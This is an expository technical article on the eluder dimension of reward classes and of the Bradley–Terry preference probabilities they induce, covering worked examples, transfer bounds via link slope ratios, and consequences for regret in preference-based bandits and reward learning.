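# Eluder dimension of reward classes and of the preference probabilities they induce under Bradley–Terry links

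## What are the eluder dimension and the Bradley–Terry model?

The eluder dimension measures how hard a class of functions is to learn from data gathered one input at a time. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a learner who has seen the function's values at all the earlier inputs could still be surprised by its value at the next one. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced it to study bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an action, sees a noisy reward and tries to maximize the total reward. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, describes comparisons between items. It gives every item a hidden score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

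The two ideas are used together when people compare outcomes instead of rating them. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, mention recommender systems, web search and the fine-tuning of language models as settings where relative judgements are easier to get than absolute ones. In fine-tuning, the Bradley–Terry model has become the default for training reward models, which score a language model's outputs, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). The learner wants high-scoring items but observes only which item wins each comparison. The win probabilities form their own class of functions, whose eluder dimension can be far larger than that of the class of score functions.

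### Rewards, differences and probabilities

Suppose a question has three candidate answers, A, B and C, worth 0, 1 and 5 to the person who judges them. Call these worths rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model the judge prefers x to y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the link, here the S-shaped logistic curve. B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, C beats B with probability σ(4) = 0.982, and C beats A with probability σ(5) = 0.993. Rewards of 100, 101 and 105 would produce the same probabilities. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that comparisons can therefore determine rewards only up to an added constant.

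The learner starts with a reward class R, a set of candidate reward functions, and assumes that the true one, r*, belongs to it. (The usual name for this assumption is realizability.) Two further classes follow from R:

- The difference class ΔR contains the functions (x, y) → r(x) − r(y), one for each r in R.
- The probability class P contains the functions (x, y) → σ(r(x) − r(y)).

Functions in R take a single item as input, while functions in ΔR and P take a pair. An item may be an answer, a product, or a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of an agent's states and actions in one episode.

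Two candidates can differ substantially in R and ΔR but very little in P. For example, the true rewards (0, 1, 5) and a wrong candidate (0, 1, 8) differ by 3 on answer C in R. In ΔR they also differ by 3 on the pair (C, B), where the gaps are 4 and 7. In P the probabilities for that pair are 0.982 and 0.999, which differ by less than 0.02. A judge who compares C with B will therefore prefer C almost equally often whichever candidate is true.

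Regret is what the learner loses by not knowing the best item from the start. In round t the learner offers a pair (xₜ, yₜ) and observes which one wins. If x* is the best item, the average regret of that round is

r*(x*) − (r*(xₜ) + r*(yₜ))/2,

and the total over T rounds is the quantity that most theorems bound. A bound that grows more slowly than T means that the loss per round shrinks to zero. Authors differ in the details. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, add up the shortfalls of both items, which doubles the number. Weak regret, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues also define, counts only the better item of the pair. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, leave the reward scale altogether and add up how far the best policy's chance of beating each chosen policy exceeds one half.

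If a learner offers the pair (C, B), the average regret is 2, the two-item sum is 4, the weak regret is 0 and the regret in probabilities is 0.482. Replacing B with the worse answer A raises the average regret by 0.5 but the regret in probabilities by only 0.011. Bounds on these quantities are therefore not interchangeable, and a small regret in probabilities can accompany a large loss of reward.

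### How long can a sequence keep surprising?

Russo and Van Roy explain the name with a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters. Each statement she makes must not follow from what she has already said. The eluder dimension is the number of such statements she can make.

The formal version has two steps. Take a class F of real-valued functions and a scale ε > 0. An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if F contains two functions f and g that nearly agree on the past,

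√((f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))²) ≤ ε,

and still differ at the new input, f(x) − g(x) > ε. The eluder dimension dim(F, ε) is then the length of the longest sequence such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every element is ε′-independent of its predecessors. The freedom to choose a larger ε′ looks odd at first. It guarantees that the dimension can only grow as ε shrinks, which the proofs need.

The eluder dimension of a class with one unknown parameter can be computed by hand. Let F contain the functions f(x) = θx, with both θ and x between −1 and 1, and fix the scale at 0.1. Two members with parameters θ and θ′ differ at x by δx, where δ = θ − θ′ is at most 2. A new input therefore passes the test only if its size exceeds both 0.05 (otherwise even δ = 2 produces too small a difference) and the square root of the sum of the squares of all earlier inputs. The sequence is longest when each input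 is barely large enough to pass. The first input is then just above 0.05, and the second is slightly larger. After that the sum of squares doubles at each step, so the next eight inputs are roughly 0.07, 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.57 and 0.80. An eleventh input would have to exceed 1.13, which lies outside the domain, so the dimension at scale 0.1 is ten.

A single noiseless observation of θx at any nonzero x would settle θ, but the definition tolerates a small total disagreement on past inputs. Weak inputs leave θ loosely determined within that tolerance, which is why one unknown number allows ten surprises. Order also matters, because no later input could have been a surprise if the adversary had begun with x = 1. The same calculation gives seventeen inputs at scale 0.01 and twenty-three at 0.001, so the count grows logarithmically, by six or seven for each extra decimal place of precision.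 With d unknown coefficients, the adversary can repeat the process along each coordinate axis in turn. Russo and Van Roy prove that the adversary can't do much better than this, so dim(F, ε) is of order d·log(1/ε) for d-dimensional linear functions of bounded size.

Other classes have a much larger eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of threshold functions on the inputs 1 to n, each equal to 0 below some cut-off and 1 from the cut-off onwards, together with the function that is 0 everywhere. Suppose the true function is 0 everywhere and the inputs arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each input k, the function with its cut-off at k has agreed with the true function on every earlier input and now differs from it by 1. The dimension is therefore n for every scale below 1. The eluder dimension describes the worst order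 in which inputs could arrive, which a good algorithm may never encounter. For n = 1,000, a learner that can choose its inputs and receives noiseless answers could find the cut-off by bisection in ten questions instead of a thousand.

The VC dimension, a more familiar measure of complexity from the theory of classification, can be small even when finding the best action takes a long search. Russo and Van Roy give an example with n actions, exactly one of which has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. The VC dimension of this class is 1, and prediction is easy because always guessing 0 is wrong for only one of the n actions. But finding the action with reward 1 takes a search whose length grows with n, and the eluder dimension also grows with n.

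The definition varies slightly between papers. Wang and colleagues write "at least ε" where Russo and Van Roy write "more than ε". Li and colleagues fix one of the two functions to be the true one. This never increases the dimension, and they argue that it suffices for the known applications. With the true function fixed, the dimension is at most the number of inputs and at most the number of functions minus one.

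### From surprises to regret

The definition earns its keep through a counting lemma. Russo and Van Roy proved the original version, and Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, give a slightly more general one as their Proposition 43. Suppose that in each round t there are two functions fₜ and gₜ in F whose squared disagreements on the earlier inputs x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ sum to at most β. Then the disagreement |fₜ(xₜ) − gₜ(xₜ)| at the current input exceeds ε in at most

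(1 + β/ε²) · dim(F, ε)

rounds, however long the process runs. For the one-parameter class above, with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 101 × 10 = 1,010 rounds.

The proof combines a bound β on the two functions' total squared disagreement over earlier inputs with a pigeonhole argument. Call a round surprising if the functions disagree by more than ε on its input, and suppose that input is ε-dependent on each of several disjoint groups of earlier inputs. The functions' squared disagreements on each group must sum to at least ε², since otherwise ε-dependence would imply that they differ by at most ε on the current input. Because the groups are disjoint and the total is at most β, there are at most β/ε² groups.

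We sort the inputs from the surprising rounds into L buckets, placing each input in a bucket whose contents it is ε-independent of, until some input depends on every bucket. This takes at most L·dim(F, ε) + 1 inputs, because each bucket holds a sequence of the kind that the eluder dimension counts and so has at most dim(F, ε) inputs. Under the budget, an input from a surprising round can depend on at most β/ε² disjoint groups, so L is at most β/ε². With N surprising rounds, we can take L to be about N/dim(F, ε) − 1, which gives the claimed limit on N.

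Turning a count into a regret bound requires an algorithm that loses reward only when it is uncertain. In the standard approach, called optimism, the learner keeps a confidence set of all functions that fit the past data about as well as the best fit does. It then plays the action with the highest value under any function in the set. If the true function is in the set, the regret of a round is at most the spread between the highest and lowest values that the set's functions assign to the chosen action. The learner loses little when this spread is small, and the lemma limits how often it can be large. Russo and Van Roy show that Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data, obeys a bound of the same form in expectation.

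Jin and colleagues carry out the summation by ranking the disagreements from largest to smallest. Write d for dim(F, ω) at some very small scale ω, and C for the largest possible disagreement. The d largest terms cost at most C each. Beyond those, the lemma forces the t-th largest term below √(dβ/(t − d)) as long as it exceeds ω. Terms below ω add at most Tω in all. The sum over T rounds is therefore at most

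dC + 2√(dβT) + Tω,

and with ω = 1/T the middle term dominates in the long run. Regret is of order √(dim · β · T).

The parameter β must be large enough to keep the true function in the confidence set despite random noise. This requires β to grow with the logarithm of the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F to a given accuracy. For d-dimensional linear functions, both this logarithm and the eluder dimension are of order d up to logarithmic factors, so the regret is of order d√T, which matches the best rate available for linear bandits.

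A learner can use wins and losses to infer which preference probabilities are plausible, so comparison data limit squared disagreements in P. Most definitions of regret, however, use rewards. Chen and colleagues avoid this mismatch by assuming that the class of preference probabilities has a small eluder dimension and measuring regret in probabilities too. A guarantee about rewards requires converting differences in probability into differences in reward, and the conversion factor depends on the slope of the link.

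### How much one comparison reveals

The slope of the logistic link at a reward gap z is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). It is highest at z = 0, where it equals 1/4, and falls off roughly like e^(−|z|).

The slope σ′(z) is also the curvature of the logistic loss, which learners usually minimise to fit rewards to comparisons. The loss is −log σ(z) when the first item wins and −log(1 − σ(z)) when it loses, and both expressions have second derivative σ′(z) with respect to z. Where the slope is tiny, the loss hardly changes as the estimated gap moves away from the true one.

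It is also the Fisher information that one label carries about the gap. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If n independent labels each carry information I, the best achievable standard error is about 1/√(nI) when n is large. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the formula for a judge whose attention scales the reward gap up or down. At full attention, the formula reduces to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the first item wins, and its value is largest at q = 1/2.

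The table follows from the identity 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), which appears in *Learning What to Recommend* (2026). The last column is the large-sample formula evaluated at a standard error of 0.5 on the gap.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better item wins | Slope σ′ | Inverse slope 1/σ′ | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 20 |
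| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 150 | 602 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,028 | about 88,000 |

At a gap of 10, the worse item wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so those 88,000 labels would contain about four such wins, and the estimate would depend entirely on them. Zhang and colleagues call this regime "saturation". A candidate reward function can give a very inaccurate size for a large gap and still predict almost every label correctly.

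Statisticians have found the same effect in ranking problems. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) shows that the information a game carries about a player's skill shrinks exponentially as the skill difference grows, so games between closely matched players are the most informative. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes a conflict that arises when rewards are linear in known features. An ideal comparison pairs items with very different features and has an uncertain outcome, but very different features often mean very different rewards, which make the outcome nearly certain.

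Worst-case analyses summarize this with a few constants. Let B, the gap range, be the largest absolute reward difference that the class allows. The slope floor c is the smallest value of σ′ on the interval from −B to B, the curvature constant is κ = 1/c, and the slope ratio r is the largest slope on that interval divided by the smallest. For the logistic link, κ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B) and r = κ/4 = cosh²(B/2), which is about 38 when B = 5 and about 5,500 when B = 10. Because the slope is at least c, any two gaps u and v in the interval satisfy |u − v| ≤ κ·|σ(u) − σ(v)|, so an error in probability can correspond to an error in the reward gap up to κ times as large.

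Papers use κ for different quantities. Ben Yahmed and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use it for the inverse slope, which is large. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, use it for the lower bound on the slope, which is small and which Wang and colleagues call α. A regret of order d√T/κ in Di and colleagues' notation is therefore the same rate as κd√T in Ben Yahmed and colleagues'.

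Papers that agree on the direction may still take the worst case over different sets. Ben Yahmed and colleagues take it over only the gaps that occur under the true reward function, while *Learning What to Recommend* takes it over every parameter the learner considers possible. For the three answers above, the largest true gap is 5, so κ is 150 under the first definition. Under the second, if the learner knows only that rewards lie between −5 and 5, gaps can reach 10 and κ is 22,028.

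## What changes when rewards are replaced by reward differences?

Comparisons depend on differences between rewards, and taking differences can raise or lower the eluder dimension even before the link is applied. Suppose R contains only constant functions, so every item has the same unknown reward θ. A single rating reveals θ, which comparisons cannot identify. The difference class ΔR contains only the zero function and has dimension 0, but the learner loses nothing because all items are equally good. The harder cases are those in which knowing the constant would have helped identify something else.

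*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an exact condition for a table of preference probabilities to come from a reward function. The reward gaps, obtained by inverting the link, must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For the three answers worth 0, 1 and 5, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 4 − 5 = 0. When the condition holds and the comparisons connect all the items, the probabilities determine the rewards up to an added constant.

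That condition often fails for language models. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so no comparison connects one prompt to another. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that Bradley–Terry training then leaves one free constant per prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the training loss nor which answer to that prompt scores highest. But it changes which answers are selected when someone pools answers to many prompts and keeps those with the highest scores.

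They tested how much these constants matter by having six open reward models select the top 30 percent of 1,512 answers to 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt, and repeated the selection. The subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The three models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their constants therefore contained useful information even though the training loss does not determine them, presumably because of how the network generalises across prompts.

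### Comparing everything with one opponent

Suppose every comparison uses the same opponent x₀. Through the link, the learner then observes r(x) − r(x₀), which is r(x) plus a constant that depends on r. Because their algorithm compares trajectories with one fixed trajectory, Wang and colleagues study an enlarged class R̄ that contains every function r + c with r in R and c between −H and 0, where H is the top of the reward range.

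For linear rewards the enlargement is cheap. If r(x) = θ·x with d coefficients, then θ·x + c is again linear, with c as an extra coefficient on a feature that always equals 1. Wang and colleagues get

dim(R̄, ε) ≤ C(d + 1)·ln(1 + (γ + H)/ε) + 1,

where γ bounds the length of θ and C is an absolute constant. Even the one extra dimension comes from treating c as free. In an actual comparison the constant is −θ·x₀, so the difference is θ·(x − x₀) and has only d unknowns. The same cancellation works when the learner chooses both items, and Chen and colleagues accordingly bound the dimension of linear preference models on pairs of trajectories by d times a logarithm.

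For a general class with rewards between 0 and H, and for ε below 1, Wang and colleagues prove a much weaker bound:

dim(R̄, ε) ≤ (216H/ε) · dim(R, ε/2)^1.5.

The proof starts from a sequence of m inputs. For each input xᵢ, there is a witness rᵢ + cᵢ in R̄ that differs from the true function by at least ε at xᵢ, while its squared errors on all earlier inputs sum to at most ε². The goal is to turn part of this sequence into a similar sequence for R, where the witnesses cannot include free constants.

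1. Divide the range of possible constants into bins of width ε₀. There are about H/ε₀ bins, so by the pigeonhole principle at least one contains the constants of k ≈ mε₀/H witnesses. Discard all the other inputs.
2. Replace the remaining constants by a single value c̄ from that bin, and subtract c̄ from the truth instead of adding it to the witnesses. Each error changes by at most ε₀, and over k inputs the root of the summed squares changes by at most √k·ε₀. If ε₀ is at most ε/(4√k), every witness still misses its own input by at least ε/2, and its squared errors on earlier inputs sum to at most 2ε².
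3. Apply the counting lemma from *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, which gives k ≤ (1 + 2ε²/(ε/2)²)·dim(R, ε/2) = 9·dim(R, ε/2).

Multiplying the number of bins by the limit on k gives the bound. Each bin contributes a factor of dim(R). Because rounding errors accumulate, a bin that holds more inputs must also be narrower, which raises the number of bins by a further factor of √dim(R) and brings the total power to 1.5.

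The argument requires the truth to stay fixed throughout. Wang and colleagues' formal definition lets both functions change from one input to the next, which leaves no single target from which to subtract c̄. Their application needs only the fixed-truth version, which Li and colleagues adopt. Step 3 also needs a small repair, because the lemma compares two members of R and the truth minus c̄ may lie outside R. The last witness in the bin can replace this shifted truth, since the two are within ε/4 of each other on all but at most 32 of the earlier inputs. This replaces ε/2 by ε/4 and enlarges the constant, but the dependence on H/ε and the power 1.5 do not change.

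### A class in which the constant matters

A factor of H/ε looks like something a better proof might remove. It isn't, as a class of nearly flat functions shows. Take items x₀, x₁, …, xₙ and a small height b, and for i = 1, …, n let

rᵢ(x) = 2bi + b·1[x = xᵢ],

where the last term adds b at the item xᵢ and nothing elsewhere. Each function has its own level and a single bump. With n = ⌊(H/b − 1)/2⌋, all rewards stay between 0 and H.

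This class is easy to learn from ratings. The levels are at least 2b apart and a bump adds only b, so a single noiseless rating of any item identifies the function. Two functions whose levels differ by 2bm disagree at every item by at least (2m − 1)b and at most (2m + 1)b, so their largest disagreement is at most three times their smallest. If they disagree by ε′ at a new input, they disagree by at least ε′/3 at each earlier one. With ten earlier inputs, the squared disagreements would sum to at least 10ε′²/9, which exceeds the permitted ε′². Hence the eluder dimension dim(R, ε) is at most 10 at every scale.

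Now compare each item with x₀. The levels cancel, leaving

rᵢ(xₜ) − rᵢ(x₀) = b if t = i, and 0 otherwise.

Let rₙ be the true function, and let the pairs be (x₁, x₀), (x₂, x₀) and so on. For each t up to n − 1, rₜ and rₙ give the same reward difference on every earlier pair, but their differences on the t-th pair are b apart. So dim(ΔR, b) is at least n − 1. (If the definition requires a disagreement of more than ε, the same holds at every scale just below b.) With the true function fixed, Li and colleagues' bound of one less than the number of functions makes n − 1 the maximum as well, even if the learner may pair any two items.

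For H = 1 and b = 0.001 there are 499 functions. The dimension is at most 10 for rewards and at least 498 for differences. Halving b roughly doubles the bound for differences and leaves the bound for rewards unchanged. Wang and colleagues' bound would allow a dimension of about 6.8 million, so the example confirms the growth with H/ε but does not show whether the power 1.5 is necessary.

A learner who never found the bump would lose only 0.001 per round, so the dimension is large here at a scale where mistakes have little effect. Regret bounds can still be worse, because they use the dimension at scales that shrink as T grows. The sum derived earlier was dC + 2√(dβT) + Tω, with d the dimension at scale ω. If we know only that d ≤ A/ω for some constant A, choosing ω = 1/T is useless because it allows a dimension larger than the number of rounds. The best choice is ω of order (Aβ/T)^(1/3),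 and the bound then grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. For a general class, the unknown constant can therefore worsen the guaranteed rate even before we account for the flatness of the link.

### When the learner chooses both items

Many algorithms choose both sides of the comparison, and their analyses mostly take the dimension of the difference class as given. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) explains that the dimension of R is unsuitable when whole trajectories are compared, because such comparisons do not guarantee accurate rewards for individual steps. For example, moving one unit of reward from the first step to the second in every trajectory leaves every trajectory's total unchanged. The paper's regret bound therefore contains the eluder dimension of the differences between trajectory totals. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*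 (2025) likewise defines its version of the dimension on a prompt together with a pair of responses.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, assume outright that ΔR has a finite eluder dimension. Their algorithm selects pairs of trajectories from an existing dataset to be labelled with preferences. The assumption is weak in their setting because their theorem contains the logarithm of the number of functions in ΔR. The theorem is therefore informative only when ΔR is finite, and a finite class always has a finite eluder dimension. Li and colleagues note that even when both functions may vary, the dimension cannot exceed the number of pairs of functions.

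After K queries, the part of Yang and colleagues' error bound that comes from preferences is proportional to √(dim(ΔR, 1/K)/K), up to constants and logarithmic factors. This part shrinks only if the dimension at scale 1/K grows more slowly than K. Linear classes easily meet this condition because their dimension grows with log K. If a class's dimension at scale ε grew in proportion to 1/ε, this part of the bound would stay constant as K increased.

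No published bound on dim(ΔR) in terms of dim(R) appears to cover freely chosen pairs in a general class. Wang and colleagues' proof does not extend to such pairs because it uses one constant per function, and each new opponent introduces another. In this setting, no bound polynomial in dim(R) and H/ε can hold.

An example with n prompts and n candidate reward functions shows this. Each prompt j has two answers, xⱼ and yⱼ. For each function rᵢ and prompt j, a separate fair coin flip determines whether rᵢ assigns 3b or 0 to both answers. Each rᵢ then assigns an extra b to the single answer xᵢ. All rewards lie between 0 and 4b, so H/b is only 4. Taking the difference between the rewards of a prompt's two answers cancels their shared value and leaves only the added b, so dim(ΔR, b) ≥ n − 1, as before.

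Ratings reveal the coins, since two functions whose coins differ at a prompt disagree by at least 2b on both of its answers. No two functions disagree by more than 4b. Therefore, if two functions nearly agree on the past inputs, in the sense of the definition, their coins differ on at most four of those inputs. Long runs of matching coins are improbable, and adding up the probabilities over all sequences of inputs and pairs of functions shows that, for some outcome of the coins, dim(R) is at most a constant times log n at every scale. For a million functions, this calculation gives a dimension of at most 600 for R and at least 999,999 for ΔR.

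The coin values act as the free constants that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe, one for each prompt. If the learner compares every answer with the same x₀, only one constant per function disappears and the coin values remain visible. The dimension at scale b then stays within a constant times (log n)^1.5, by Wang and colleagues' bound.

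## How much can the link function raise the dimension?

Converting rewards to reward differences can raise the eluder dimension by any amount. The effect of converting differences to probabilities is easier to control, because the link acts on each pair's gap separately and preserves the order of the gaps. It can only stretch some disagreements between candidates more than others. The slope ratio r measures how uneven the stretching is, and r² limits how much the dimension can change in either direction.

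### The transfer bound

Let L be the largest slope of σ on the interval from −B to B and c the smallest, so that r = L/c. If two candidates assign the gaps u and v to the same pair, then

c·|u − v| ≤ |σ(u) − σ(v)| ≤ L·|u − v|.

For the logistic link with B = 5, two candidates that disagree by 1 about a gap therefore disagree by between 0.0066 and 0.25 about the probability. This inequality and the counting lemma together give

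dim(P, ε) ≤ (1 + r²) · dim(ΔR, ε/L)

and, in the other direction,

dim(ΔR, ε) ≤ (1 + r²) · dim(P, cε).

Both bounds are direct derivations, not theorems quoted from a paper. The first takes three steps.

1. Take a sequence of m pairs of the kind that dim(P, ε) counts. At some scale ε′ ≥ ε, each pair comes with two functions in P that differ by more than ε′ on that pair, while their squared disagreements on all earlier pairs sum to at most ε′².
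2. Replace the two functions in P by the functions in ΔR that produced them. By the left half of the inequality, their squared disagreements on earlier pairs now sum to at most ε′²/c². By the right half, they differ by more than ε′/L on the new pair.
3. Apply the counting lemma to ΔR, with β = ε′²/c² and the threshold ε′/L. Dividing β by the squared threshold gives L²/c² = r², so m is at most (1 + r²)·dim(ΔR, ε′/L). The dimension can only grow as the scale shrinks, so ε can replace ε′.

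The proof of the second bound applies the link to a sequence in ΔR. The squared disagreements on earlier pairs then sum to at most L²ε′², and the disagreement on the new pair exceeds cε′. The ratio of L²ε′² to (cε′)² is again r².

The factor 1 + r² can be lowered slightly, to ⌈r²⌉. In the bucket argument behind the counting lemma, a pair can here depend on fewer than r² buckets, so ⌈r²⌉ buckets are enough to place every pair, and m is at most ⌈r²⌉ times the dimension. When r = 1 the factor is 1, as expected for a link that only rescales.

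Comparing two candidates shows where the square comes from. Let B = 10, and suppose the candidates disagree by 1 about every gap. On a lopsided pair, where their gaps are 9 and 10, their probabilities differ by only 0.000078. On an even pair, where their gaps are 0 and 1, the probabilities differ by 0.231, about 3,000 times as much. The definition of the eluder dimension sums squared disagreements, so it takes about 8.8 million lopsided pairs to match one even pair. An adversary can therefore present millions of lopsided pairs first, and an even pair will still be a surprise.

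The transfer bound allows for the extreme case, where every earlier pair lies where the link is flattest and the new pair lies where it is steepest. It doesn't account for whether any reward class has enough candidate reward functions to produce such a sequence.

### Linear rewards

Suppose the reward is linear in d known features, r(x) = θ·φ(x). The gap between x and y is then θ·(φ(x) − φ(y)), and P is a generalised linear model, meaning a linear function passed through an increasing link. Russo and Van Roy bounded the dimension of such models in their original paper, which did not deal with preferences. Their bound is of order d·r²·log(1/ε) if we leave the other constants in the logarithm aside. Chen and colleagues restate it for preferences between trajectories, in their Remark 3.6, as

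d · r² · log(r·G·S·L/ε), up to a constant factor,

where G bounds the length of a pair's feature vector and S the length of θ. They take the largest and smallest slopes over every parameter in the class, so r depends on the whole class and not only on the true rewards.

Russo and Van Roy prove the bound with a matrix V that records which feature directions the earlier inputs have covered. V starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and each input with feature vector φ adds φφᵀ to it. An input can count as a surprise only if it points far enough in a direction that V has not covered, meaning φᵀV⁻¹φ ≥ 1/(2r²). Each surprise therefore multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1 + 1/(2r²). Because the feature vectors have bounded length, the determinant can grow only about as fast as k^d over k inputs. Exponential growth from the surprises would exceed this polynomial limit after roughly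 2r²d surprises, times a logarithm. The multiplier per surprise is 1.5 for a linear link but only 1.00035 for the logistic link with B = 5, so the bound allows far more surprises in the logistic case.

The transfer bound gives the same result without using the matrix a second time. Li and colleagues work out explicit constants for both the linear and the generalised linear case. With their definition, which fixes the true function, the dimension of a linear class is at most

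4.75 · d · ln(24G²S²/ε²),

and the dimension of a generalised linear class is at most

4.75 · d · r² · ln(24G²S²L²/ε²).

The proof of the transfer bound also works with a fixed true function. Inserting the linear bound at scale ε/L into the sharper form of the transfer bound recovers the generalised linear bound, except that r² is rounded up to a whole number. The general argument therefore gives almost as tight a bound as the specialised one, and it also applies to reward classes that have no useful features.

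Li and colleagues also correct the original formula. Russo and Van Roy leave the feature length G out of the logarithm. This can't be right, because doubling every feature and halving θ leaves every function in the class unchanged. Their logarithm also contains an extra r², which matters when r is large and which a slightly better final step removes. With B = 10, G = 1, S = 10 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm falls from about 31 to about 14.

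The factor in front of the logarithm matters far more. With ten features, a scale of 0.01, G = 1 and S = B, increasing B from 1 to 10 raises the bound for the linear class, at the matching scale of 0.04, from about 460 to about 670. The same increase raises the bound for the probabilities from about 740 to about 20 billion.

Regret grows with the square root of the dimension, so a factor of r² in the dimension becomes a factor of r in the regret. Russo and Van Roy obtain a regret of order r·d·√T, up to logarithms. The factor r predates the eluder dimension. It was already in the best earlier bound for generalised linear bandits, which Russo and Van Roy improved only by a power of log T.

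The r² factor also persists when each observation has several components. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extends the bound to functions with n outputs, each passed through the link separately, giving a dimension of order r²·n·p for p features. This would cover a judge who compares two answers on n separate criteria, but not one who picks the best of several answers, because each answer's chance of being picked then depends on all the scores.

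All of these are upper bounds. Li and colleagues described it as an open question whether the factor r² is needed. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) have since proved a lower bound exponential in the reward range for a closely related class.

### How large is the slope ratio?

For the logistic link, r = cosh²(B/2). The probit link, a common alternative, uses the standard normal cumulative distribution function instead of the logistic curve. Its slope is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so r = exp(B²/2).

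| Gap range B | Logistic r | Logistic r² | Probit r | Probit r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.6 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 5.7 | 7.39 | 55 |
| 5 | 37.6 | 1,400 | 270,000 | 72 billion |
| 10 | 5,500 | 30 million | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The logistic link barely raises the dimension when rewards differ by at most 1. Once B exceeds about 3, each unit increase in B multiplies r² by roughly e², or 7.4.

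The probit columns look much worse than they are because the two links measure gaps in different units. Comparing the links at the same win probability is fairer, and there the probit link has the smaller slope ratio. A gap of 5 gives a win probability of 0.9933 under the logistic link, but under the probit link the worse item wins only about three times in ten million. The probit link reaches 0.9933 at a gap of about 2.47, where r is about 21, compared with 38 for the logistic link. At the win probability given by a logistic gap of 10, the probit ratio is about 2,100 and the logistic ratio is 5,500.

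For the logistic link, r = 1/(4q(1 − q)), where q is the highest win probability that the class allows. If the best item beats the worst at most 90 percent of the time, r² is below 8. If that limit is 99.9 percent, r² is about 63,000.

Careless judges don't reduce the ratio between slopes, even though they keep the observed win rates away from 0 and 1. If a judge tosses a coin to decide a fifth of all comparisons, every slope shrinks by a fifth.

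B can be large when people compare whole trajectories, as in the setting of Chen and colleagues. If each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, one trajectory may earn a total of H and another may earn 0, so B can be as large as H. For the logistic link, r² is then close to e^(2H)/16, which is 30 million for ten steps and about 10¹⁶ for twenty. Regret bounds like that of Chen and colleagues are polynomial in H and in the dimension of P, so substituting this bound on the dimension may make them exponential in H.

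Rescaling the rewards does not remove the problem. Dividing every total by H brings the rewards into the range from 0 to 1, but the judge's behaviour stays the same, so the link has to become σ(Hz). This multiplies every slope by H, so the ratio r does not change. Having the judge compare two-step segments instead of whole trajectories would help, provided that such short comparisons are enough to learn the rewards. B would then be 2 and r² would be 5.7.

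A linear link avoids the factor. With σ(z) = 1/2 + z/(2B), every slope equals 1/(2B), so r = 1 and dim(P, ε) = dim(ΔR, 2Bε). This requires a strong assumption about the judge, that one unit of reward changes the win probability by the same amount whether the items are close or far apart in reward. The line also reaches probabilities of 0 and 1 at gaps of −B and B and can't continue beyond them, so the slope must be set by the largest possible gap.

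The opposite extreme is a judge who always picks the better item. The link is then a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero and has zero slope everywhere else, so no finite L exists and the transfer bound fails. The dimension becomes infinite even for rewards with two coefficients. For example, suppose item x has features (u, −1), with u between 0 and 1, and is compared with an item whose features are both 0. If θ = (1, t), the gap is u − t, and x wins exactly when u exceeds t.

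Let the true t be 1, so that x always loses, and let u increase from one comparison to the next. The candidates t then behave like the threshold functions described earlier, but with infinitely many cut-offs, so there can be infinitely many surprises. Li and colleagues note that linear classifiers in general have infinite dimension. The gaps, however, are linear in two unknowns, so their dimension is only of order log(1/ε).

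Real judges fall between these extremes. A logistic curve σ(sz) with a large steepness s is close to a step, and its slope ratio cosh²(sB/2) grows without limit as s increases. A larger s makes answers more decisive, so it is easier to tell which of two items is better, but it also makes the worst-case sequence longer.

### When is the dimension finite?

Suppose the gaps are bounded, the link has a largest slope, and its slope floor is positive. Then P has finite dimension at every scale exactly when ΔR does. The first transfer bound shows that dim(P, ε) is finite if dim(ΔR, ε/L) is, and the second gives the converse. The logistic and probit links satisfy these conditions whenever B is finite.

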